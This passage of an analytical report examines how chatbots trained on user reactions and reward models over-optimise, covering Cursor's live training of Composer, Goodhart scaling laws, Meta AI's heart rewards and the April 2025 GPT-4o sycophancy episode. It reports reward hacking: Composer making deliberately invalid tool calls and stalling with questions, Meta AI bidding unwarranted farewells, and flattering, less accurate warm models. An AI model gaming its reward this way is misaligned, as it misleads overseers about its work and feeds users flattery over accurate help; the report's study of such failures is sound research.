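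Nearly all of the improvement depended on filtering, without which the gain was only 2.5 points. The filter removed revisions that a conventional reward model scored lower than the original reply, along with other low-quality examples. User complaints therefore supplemented conventional preference data rather than replacing it. The researchers also replaced ChatGPT's replies in the log with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages, so some complaints must have referred to faults that the new reply didn't have. This may be one reason the unfiltered data worked so poorly.

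*WildReward* instead used follow-up messages to train a reward model. After discarding ambiguous messages, the researchers had about 186,000 examples on a four-point scale from rejection to satisfaction. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the correct answer when the wrong one has a more appealing style. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. The *WildReward* model scored 86.0% on RewardBench, well below the best conventional model's 95.1%. When the researchers used a *WildReward* model to train Llama 3.1 8B, its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used a conventional reward model. Labels from follow-up messages can therefore compete with paid comparisons, at least after another model has cleaned them.

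Users sometimes complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. During cleaning, the researchers corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. This correction raised the share of test cases in which the 4-billion-parameter version scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. It also lowered the share of harmless requests for which the model scored a helpful answer above a refusal from 97% to 72%.

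These complaints were real, and a reward model could predict them correctly, so this is signal error. Because refusals are rare in chat logs, a few hundred bad labels can make up most of what a reward model learns about refusals.

### Live training at Cursor

All of these studies used old logs. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described how Cursor, an AI programming tool, learns from its current users. The company releases a version of its coding model, Composer, and turns users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. Unlike the MIT group's fixed log, this system collects users' reactions to each new version, so the next cycle can correct a reply that the model had overrated.

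In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company gave no margins of error. Delays also fell by 10.3%. Chai's experiments found that speed alone can change how people use a chatbot, so some of the improvement may not come from better code.

Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking. Composer works on programs by calling tools that read files or run commands. In one case, Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

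A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a successful attempt earns 1 point, a failed one loses 1 point and a discarded one counts as zero. If the chance of success is p, the expected reward for trying is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is negative whenever p is below 50%. At 30%, for example, trying earns −0.4 on average, which is worse than the zero a broken call earns. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

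The other hack was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some of these questions were presumably useful, since Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward gave it no reason to stop asking, and the share of replies with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

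BlenderBot also asked more questions when the researchers selected for user reactions, though probably for a different reason. In a chat, a question invites another message, whereas at Cursor, asking one postponed work that might earn a penalty. At Meta, Nie and colleagues found that a model trained on thumbs-up reactions undervalued clarifying questions. How a developer turns user responses into rewards can therefore make questions too common or too rare.

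Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in live training because real users object to faults that a benchmark would not penalize. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. This is true by definition, but both hacks arose because the reward did not capture what users want. Users also object only to faults they notice. Feedback on Composer's edits usually arrives within an hour, so an edit that stays in the code and causes a failure a month later would still count as a success.

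## How the harm grows as a reward model is optimised harder

Chai moved from choosing among four drafts to reinforcement learning, which Cursor also uses, so it matters how quickly the harm from a flawed reward grows as a developer optimises it harder. The most careful measurements come from reward models trained on comparisons rather than user behaviour, but much of what they show applies to both.

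### A large model in place of people

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of a huge number of replies, and asking people would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a chatbot against each smaller model and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

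Simple formulas fit the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised chatbot and the original. Then

best-of-N: true reward = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(a − b × log d)

The original chatbot's reward is set to zero. Roughly, a measures how quickly optimisation raises the true reward at first, and b measures how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-N selection raises the true reward to a peak of 1 at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats. The true reward falls back to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, and further optimisation makes the chatbot worse than the original.

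The reinforcement learning curve is flatter. It peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, rather than twice. With the same a and b, the peak would come at d = 20, or about 400 nats. The real values of a and b differ between the two methods, so this isn't a forecast. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same gain. The two methods looked much more alike when they compared them by the smaller model's score. A given number of nats therefore reflects different amounts of optimisation in different methods.

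The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so the true reward peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did barely better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times didn't help. A developer who relies on rare votes could easily fall short of such a threshold.

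The size of the chatbot mattered less. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but the true reward of both peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early, because the true reward at any given distance from the starting model was no higher with the penalty than without it. The MIT group's penalty looked much more useful, probably because their chatbots learned from a fixed log and badly overestimated the value of replies that weren't in it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the reward model scored everything the chatbots wrote. The researchers warn that their result may also depend on training settings.

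Overoptimisation also happens without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a chatbot on the comparisons themselves, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these algorithms, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for the length of replies did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

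The newest measurements are clearer about data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then chose the best of up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

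where σ is the spread of true quality among replies, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all replies that suit a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Even perfect use of the data can do no better than pick the best of those.

Once the divergence K exceeds log M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimisation can't bring any more real improvement. The useful amount of divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, and ten times as many comparisons allows about 2.3 extra nats. In the experiments, the peak true reward grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well, but both fitted far better than growth in proportion to M. The pattern held when the researchers added enough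 random noise to flip a third of the labels, which is encouraging for anyone working with noisy user signals. However, they did not test systematic errors or human preferences, or train a chatbot.

A developer can also collect fresh labels as the chatbot changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that if their formula holds at each stage, splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds b × d × log k to the true reward. Two rounds add 0.69 × b × d, four add 1.39 × b × d and eight add 2.08 × b × d, so each new round adds less than the last. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes retraining as a way to slow over-optimisation, with diminishing returns. Cursor's five-hour cycle is an extreme version of this approach.

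### How hard Chai and BlenderBot pushed

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N selection is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula gives an upper bound on the divergence, not the exact value many papers had assumed. If a chatbot has only two possible replies, each equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many drafts it writes. The formula is accurate when the chatbot is unlikely to write the same draft twice, which is probably true of most chat replies longer than a few words.

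By this formula, Chai's usual best of 4 amounts to at most 0.64 nats per reply, and its best of 16 to 1.84. Pang and colleagues' best of 20 for BlenderBot comes to 2.05. These are small next to the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached with the same method. The divergences add up over a conversation, to about 7 nats for eleven replies at best of 4, but the figure per reply is the fairer comparison because the reward model scores one reply at a time.

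Success at this level is weak evidence of how full training would turn out, because a test at best of 4 mainly measures a, while the outcome of heavy optimisation depends on b. The term containing b hardly matters at small distances. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.25, errors subtract only 0.16 from a gain of 0.80 at best of 4, but they subtract 4 at d = 4.

Best-of-N also has a limit that reinforcement learning lacks. It can only choose among the drafts, so best of 4 can make a reply at most four times as likely. Suppose one draft in 10,000 begs a lonely user not to leave, and the reward model gives such drafts its highest score. With best of 4, users see them at most four times in 10,000 replies, and Chai's twelve-hour tests would probably not detect the effect. Reinforcement learning could make the same plea common. Pang and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning and say that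 it might need measures against reward gaming, because their classifiers are imperfect.

### Signal error comes on top

The gold experiments measure only reward model error. The gold model both produces the labels and scores the result, so in this report's terms it plays the role of the signal, and the experiments don't measure the gap between the signal and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

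One of the paper's examples happens to show the missing gap between the gold model's scores and the quality of the answers. The chatbot answered a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, and a small reward model chose the best of an increasing number of answers. With 10 candidates it chose a sponge, the usual answer, which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 it chose a tornado (−0.34), and with 30,000 a pothole (0.55). The tornado was the small model's error, since the gold model gave it a low score. But the gold model itself scored the pothole above the sponge, and more training on its labels would not correct that.

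The table gives an invented example of how the two errors combine. The signal follows the earlier curve, with a = 1 and b = 0.25. Helpfulness follows the same formula with b = 0.5, assuming that signal error reduces helpfulness as much as reward model error does.

| Drafts per reply | KL (nats) | Signal | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
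| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 | −0.52 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | −1.84 |

Helpfulness peaks at about six drafts, while users' reactions keep improving up to 148. A developer who ran live tests and stopped as soon as those reactions stopped improving would have ended up with a chatbot no more helpful than the original.

A better reward model could make this worse. Suppose more data halves the reward model's share of the error, so that b falls to 0.125 for the signal and 0.375 for helpfulness. The chatbot is then more helpful than before at any given distance. But the signal doesn't peak until d = 4, and a developer who optimises that far ends up with a helpfulness of −2. Retraining on fresh user data has the same drawback, because it postpones the point at which the signal starts to fall and gives the developer a reason to stop.

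No one has measured the second curve for a real user signal, and it might be much flatter than in this example. If a signal had no systematic error, the two columns would be identical. The example only shows that the signal's peak is not a reliable guide to where helpfulness peaks.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, all of which can affect a reward based on sentiment or session length:

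- **Regressional:** selecting for a proxy also selects for its noise. A draft may score well on predicted sentiment because it is helpful, or because similar drafts in the log happened to reach cheerful users.
- **Extremal:** optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. In a log where few replies end with a question, those that do may lead to longer and better conversations. Once every reply ends with one, users may find the chatbot tiresome.
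- **Causal:** the developer raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. An absorbing story makes a conversation long, but a chatbot can also make it long by giving out a recipe one step per message.
- **Adversarial:** someone with other goals exploits the proxy. Users who know that praise trains the chatbot could thank it warmly each time it breaks a safety rule.

The regressional form has exact mathematics in the simplest case. Suppose a reply's score is its helpfulness plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. If we measure everything from its average, then

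expected helpfulness = score × Var(helpfulness) / (Var(helpfulness) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If helpfulness has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 3, only a quarter of any high score is real. Choosing the best of 4 drafts then gives an average score of 2.1 and an average helpfulness of 0.5. The best of 20 scores 3.7, with a helpfulness of 0.9. A developer who believed the scores would expect four times the actual benefit, but more selection would still always help.

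Regressional error of this kind therefore can't explain why the true reward eventually fell in the gold experiments. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the extremal form, which they link to b. Their example is a reward model that learns that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answer. They link the regressional form to a, and think their chatbots were too weak to produce the adversarial form.

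A developer can estimate regressional shrinkage from a small experiment and allow for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that extremal failures are harder to anticipate, because the behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. A test that picks the best of 4 replies stays among ordinary replies, so it may show nothing unusual.

### When a KL penalty offers no protection

The normal distribution has thin tails, so very large errors almost never occur. The results change under distributions that produce such errors more often. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising a measure is merely useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal.

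In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the KL penalty when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a reward above x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. They proved that if the original chatbot's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target reward, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however low, some chatbot meets both. If true value is light-tailed, that chatbot's average true value is almost the same as the original's.

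The trick is to do something extreme very rarely. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. One reply in a billion then scores above 1,000. If the trained chatbot gives such replies 1% of the time, its average reward rises by at least 10 points, and the divergence is only about

0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000000001) = 0.16 nats

The policy can achieve the same gain with less KL divergence by producing higher-scoring replies less often. Replies that score above a million are far rarer, but producing them once in 100,000 replies also adds 10 points to the average score and increases the divergence by only about 0.0003 nats. With a light tail such as e^(−t), each of these strategies would increase the divergence by about 10 nats, so the penalty would discourage them.

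Despite the word "catastrophic", such a chatbot needn't be worse than the original. It behaves normally almost all the time and earns its reward from rare replies that may be worthless. The harm is that the developer sees a huge reward and a tiny divergence and concludes that training went well. The theorem shows only that such chatbots exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence.

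If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that true value can grow without limit as the developer loosens the penalty. They examined two open reward models to see which case is realistic, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. An automated search found a string of text that raised one model's score from 0.33 to 2.24, but the string was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence, for a gain of only 0.02 in average reward.

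True reward fell in the gold experiments even though the reward models may have been light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues' explanation is that a reward model's errors aren't independent of quality. Replies that it greatly overrates tend to be bad, such as the tornado reply. Over-optimisation can therefore happen without heavy tails, and their absence doesn't make a reward safe.

### Is session length heavy-tailed?

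Raw conversation lengths are heavy-tailed. Irvine and colleagues counted 531,044 conversations on Chai on one day in October 2022. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. That last group adds at least five messages to the average. The tail roughly follows a power law with a slope of −1.8, and an exact power law with that slope would have no finite average.

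Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires a finite average. Real conversations can't go on forever, so their average length is finite in practice, but the lengths still behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that matters. The theorem also assumes that the chatbot's words alone determine the reward, which is a harder condition to meet because the length of a conversation also depends on the user.

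Even so, a developer would be unwise to use the raw message count as a reward. If the share of conversations with more than 5,000 messages doubled to 0.2%, the average would rise by at least five messages, but the KL divergence measured over whole conversations would be only about 0.0004 nats. A chatbot could therefore get a large reward by drawing a very small number of people into thousands of messages each, while the KL penalty stayed tiny and typical conversations looked almost unchanged.

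Chai, like Pang and colleagues, avoided this by using a classifier's probability as the reward. No reply can score above 1, so a chatbot can't raise its average much with a few extreme replies. Kwa and colleagues confirm that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, but warn that capping a reward can cause errors when extreme outcomes matter, as with a trading program's profits. That is hardly a concern here, since a conversation of 5,000 messages is unlikely to be worth 500 times as much to the user as one of ten.

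The protection depends on the reward being bounded, as a probability is. A developer might instead use a typical classifier's raw score, the log-odds, which has no upper limit. Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds less than 0.01 to a reward based on probability but 4.6 to one based on log-odds. Kwa and colleagues' tests suggest that an unbounded score isn't necessarily heavy-tailed, but without a bound, heavy tails are no longer ruled out.

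A bounded reward does not prevent ordinary over-optimisation. A chatbot that learns to flatter everyone might raise the predicted chance of a warm response from 0.6 to 0.9 without any extreme scores. The theorem about catastrophic over-optimisation is therefore a poor description of the reward models that Chai and Pang et al. built. The more relevant danger is the pattern in the gold experiments, where the gold score rose and then fell.

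Heavy tails can still cause problems when a company compares finished chatbots, because choosing the best of many versions is also a form of optimisation. If Chai had ranked its versions by uncapped average length, the top one would often have been whichever happened to have a few extremely long conversations. Its 100-message limit removed that risk, but it meant ignoring the users who talked to the chatbot most.

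## Rewarding heart reactions in Meta AI

Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose assistant, that differed only in how much a predicted heart reaction counted towards the reward, and then gave all three to real users. Gao and colleagues had studied over-optimisation using a model in place of people, whereas this study examined a deployed chatbot at increasing weights on a real user signal.

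### Why hearts

A Meta AI user can long-press a reply and leave a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. To choose between these signals, the researchers looked at how people's first-day reactions related to whether they were still active between days 8 and 14. They controlled for how many prompts each person sent and how often that person generated images.

Users whose share of replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same difference in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. Odds are the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning, so an 8% increase turns a 50% chance into about 52%.

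Ten percentage points is a large difference for a signal that users leave on about 0.1% of messages. Meta's most successful version raised the rate only from 0.1% to 0.128%. If the regression described cause and effect, that increase would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%. The true effect could be larger, because each heart may represent many satisfied users who didn't react. It could also be zero, since friendly people may both leave more hearts and return more often. The live test could have helped settle this, but Han and colleagues reported no retention figures from it.

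### A reward model for a rare signal

The reward model was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It read up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message and the chatbot's reply, and estimated the probability that the user would give the reply a heart. Only about one in 1,000 replies gets a heart, so a classifier that never predicted one would be right 99.9% of the time. The researchers therefore chose their million training examples so that 10% had hearts. This inflates the scores, but it shouldn't change which of two replies scores higher. A reply with a real chance of one in 1,000 scores about 0.1.

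On 5,000 later conversations, the model scored a reply with a heart above a reply without one about 85% of the time. Part of this accuracy may come from recognising the kind of conversation. Hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and what Han and colleagues call "AI bonding", so a model can do fairly well by distinguishing a love letter from a tax question. Training a chatbot requires ranking several replies to the same message, which is harder.

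The researchers tested whether a model can learn such rankings from labels on single replies. They took a public dataset of paired comparisons from Anthropic, randomly discarded one reply from each pair, and labeled the other good or bad according to the annotator's choice. A model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on the full pairs. However, each label came from comparing two replies to the same conversation, so the conversation's subject could not explain the label, as it can explain a heart. Real hearts are therefore harder to learn from than the labels in this test.

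### Three versions of Meta AI

The researchers combined the heart reward, weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3, with a helpfulness reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, weighted at 0.7, and a safety reward model, weighted at 0.3. They used a variant of a method that *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, 2024) proposed for training on several objectives at once. The chatbot, which had 70 billion parameters, repeatedly wrote four replies and learned from the best one, with a KL penalty for drifting. Although each round chose from only four replies, training ran for about 10,000 steps, so the chatbot could change much more than Chai's did in 2023.

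Each reward had its own set of prompts. The heart reward scored replies to messages from real users, and the paper's description suggests that no other reward scored those replies.

In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
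| Change in the heart reward model's score | – | +18% | +33% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence interval for the larger gain in hearts runs from about 19% to 37%, and for the smaller gain from about 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Meta randomised users, and some people leave many hearts while most leave none. If this clustering raised the variance by even a fifth, the smaller gain would no longer be statistically significant.

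Han and colleagues describe the falls in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero, but the gaps between scores are more meaningful. Under the standard formula for paired comparisons, a gap of 0.07 implies that annotators would prefer the original chatbot's reply about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 implies about 56%. The loss at the higher weight is real but moderate, at least by the reward model's estimate.

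Helpfulness fell even though the researchers had found that hearts and helpfulness were generally correlated. They attribute the drop to the limits of a training run, in which optimizing for hearts leaves less room to improve on the other goals. Alternatively, the heart reward may have actively favoured less helpful replies. Training a fourth version with an unrelated reward in place of hearts would help to distinguish these explanations.

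The most visible change was in tone. A sentiment classifier rated the replies more positive, and the researchers noticed more exclamation marks and a "bubbly" manner. Reply length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

### The farewell hack

The version with the highest weight also began saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye and wished them well, then said goodbye several more times as the user kept typing gibberish. In another example, a user greeted the chatbot partway through a conversation, and a heart-trained version replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day.

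The cause is that users often leave a heart as a closing gesture. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. In a typical case, someone gets the help they wanted and says thank you, the chatbot says goodbye, and the user puts a heart on the goodbye. But the user was already pleased before the chatbot said it. The reward model had correctly learned where hearts appear, but training on it produced farewells without the good conversation that normally comes first. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of signal error causal.

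Repeated goodbyes were most common when the user's message was unclear. When the chatbot had no task to complete, a warm goodbye probably had the best predicted chance of getting a heart. After the first goodbye, the chatbot may also have copied its earlier goodbye, much as Meta's characters copied emojis from earlier messages.

Farewells, the hack that the researchers could count most easily, explain little of the 28% gain in hearts. If farewells attract twice as many hearts as other replies, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total. The rest must come from other changes the chatbot learned, such as the warmer tone or closing phrases that don't contain the word "bye".

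Both heart-trained versions also ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions as the original chatbot. In one example, a user said their day was going badly. The original ended by asking what was on their mind, while a heart-trained version said that tough times are temporary and offered a list of support resources.

Chai's length reward would instead discourage farewells and encourage questions in each of these cases. An approval signal can therefore shorten conversations that a length signal would prolong, although Han and colleagues did not report how much shorter the conversations became. Neither habit depends on what the user needs, which may be a goodbye after finishing a task or a question on a bad day.

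### What a correlation of 0.95 shows

Before training on hearts, the researchers checked whether their reward model could predict how users would react to a new chatbot. They had ten earlier candidates for Meta AI answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the reward model's scores for each. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta had tested each candidate on users. With only ten chatbots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is high even at the low end.

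This is good evidence that the reward model's error is low, but it has two limits. It is based on averages over thousands of replies, where mistakes about individual replies largely cancel out. Also, none of the ten candidates had been trained directly on hearts, so their replies were similar to those the reward model was trained on.

The later live test partly removes the second limit. The reward model's average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two heart-trained versions, while real hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed and the scores are inflated, but both predictions fall within the margins of error. The reward model apparently still worked on chatbots that had been trained against it, even though those chatbots responded to gibberish by saying goodbye.

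The correlation compares predicted hearts with real hearts, so it doesn't measure signal error, the gap between hearts and what users want. If the ten chatbots had differed only in how much they flattered people, and users had rewarded flattery with hearts, a reward model that detected flattery would have achieved the same 0.95.

Han and colleagues recommend using the score to block any new version that would receive fewer hearts. They add that the score needs separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because on its own it would mainly measure positive tone. They nevertheless call hearts "a solid proxy for user satisfaction". The regression on retention supports that claim, but it is much weaker evidence than the 0.95.

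### Refusals and facts

Users rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, so the reward model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals. The researchers tried removing such examples from the training data with a small safety classifier, but this hardly helped. They left the data as it was and relied on the safety reward to compensate, but safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point in both heart-trained versions. The researchers gave no margins of error for these rates, so the increase may be partly due to chance. *WildReward* had much more success correcting labels for the same problem, but its users had complained in words, which show what they objected to in a way that a missing heart doesn't.

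The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. People left hearts on factual answers that they perceived as correct. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for tone and style. They reported no test of factual accuracy for the heart-trained chatbots, so it is unclear whether the warmer tone made them less accurate.

### What a warmer tone can cost

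Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effect of tone directly. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to sound warmer without changing its facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, and asked the original and fine-tuned models questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

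The original models gave wrong answers between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the test. Warm models made more errors on all four tests, with the largest increases in medicine (8.6 percentage points) and common misconceptions (8.4). The researchers also extended some questions with a sentence such as an expression of sadness or a wrong guess at the answer.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
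|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Deference towards the chatbot | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The article's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. In a typical example from the Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the study, most models asked whether coughing can prevent a heart attack call the idea a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response".

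Several controls suggest that warmth itself caused the errors. The researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of fine-tuning it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

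These figures don't measure how rewarding hearts affected Meta AI. The study's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, includes the rewriting instructions, which called for reassurance and validation from the user's "closest and most supportive friend". That is a much bigger change in tone than a few extra exclamation marks. The warm models also learned by imitation, with no separate reward for helpfulness to limit the effect. But the experiment shows that training on tone can change a chatbot's answers, even when the training examples are meant to keep every fact. Accuracy fell most when users were sad or mistaken. Relationship support, where hearts rose sharply, probably attracts many unhappy users, so any loss of accuracy in Meta AI could have been concentrated there.

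### A small weight or a constraint

Han and colleagues tried several weights and preferred a small one, 0.1, which they judged to strike a healthy balance with no visible reward hacking. However, that weight produced about 35% of the higher weight's gain in hearts and 28% of its loss in helpfulness, but 62% of its increase in farewells. It also produced the full increase in safety violations and the full drop in follow-up questions seen at the higher weight. These comparisons are rough because the gain in hearts is imprecise, but the smaller weight seems to have made the hack less conspicuous without making it much rarer for each heart gained.

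A developer who picks a weight this way also has to notice what is going wrong. Unwarranted reassurance is harder to detect than the word "bye" because it takes many forms. The researchers say that reading samples by hand doesn't scale and can miss subtle changes.

For future work they propose a constraint, under which predicted hearts would count only if a reply also had a high helpfulness score. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose both rewards run from 0 to 10. An answer scores 8 for helpfulness and 3 for hearts, and a farewell scores 6 and 9. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the totals are

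answer: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5

farewell: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9

The farewell wins because its hearts make up for its lower helpfulness. With a heart weight of 0.1, the answer wins by 5.9 to 5.1, but a farewell with a high enough heart score could still win if scores had no upper limit. If hearts count only when helpfulness is at least 7, the farewell's total falls to 4.2 however many hearts it would attract. This constraint would also require the helpfulness model to score the same replies as the heart model, which apparently didn't happen at Meta because the two models had separate prompt sets. Scoring the same replies with both models might have been enough to prevent many of the goodbyes.

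Some experimental evidence supports constraints. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 on everyday dialogue with two rewards, one for similarity to a reference reply and one for matching its intent. Quality rose with each reward up to a point and then fell. The researchers estimated the best level for each reward and trained the chatbot to reach those levels while staying close to the original model. The weights adjusted automatically during training, so a reward lost influence once it reached its target. This method gave better results than the best fixed weights they found, and quality held up better when training ran three times as long.

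Moskovitz and colleagues limit every reward, whereas Han and colleagues propose only a minimum for helpfulness. An upper limit makes sense for hearts, because it would leave little reward for getting more hearts than good conversations produce. But finding the right limit requires some measure of true quality. Moskovitz and colleagues used a set of automatic text measures, and setting the targets 10% too high made the results worse. Meta would need something like follow-up surveys or fact-checks of real conversations.

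A constraint also works only if its measure detects the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models kept nearly all their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception among the smallest models, and they refused harmful requests about as often as before. Most of them would have passed a rule that warmth must not lower those scores. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Whether either approach preserves both qualities is still unknown. Meta's three rewards came close to the first suggestion, but its helpfulness model was trained on annotators' preferences, and annotators can also mistake a warm answer for a correct one.

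Meta's team for AI characters was more cautious with hearts. Nie and colleagues trained a model to predict heart reactions but dropped it in favour of models that predicted thumbs-up reactions and whether the user would continue the conversation, which had performed more consistently.

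## The April 2025 ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, to all ChatGPT users and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI had trained the model with a reward similar to Meta's, but it has published far less about it than Meta, which disclosed the weights it gave to hearts and compared three versions of its chatbot. Most of what is known about the cause of the flattery comes from OpenAI's own posts and from journalists who interviewed its staff.

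### How several rewards combine

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes how the company trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The signals measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company did not say what the primary signal measures.

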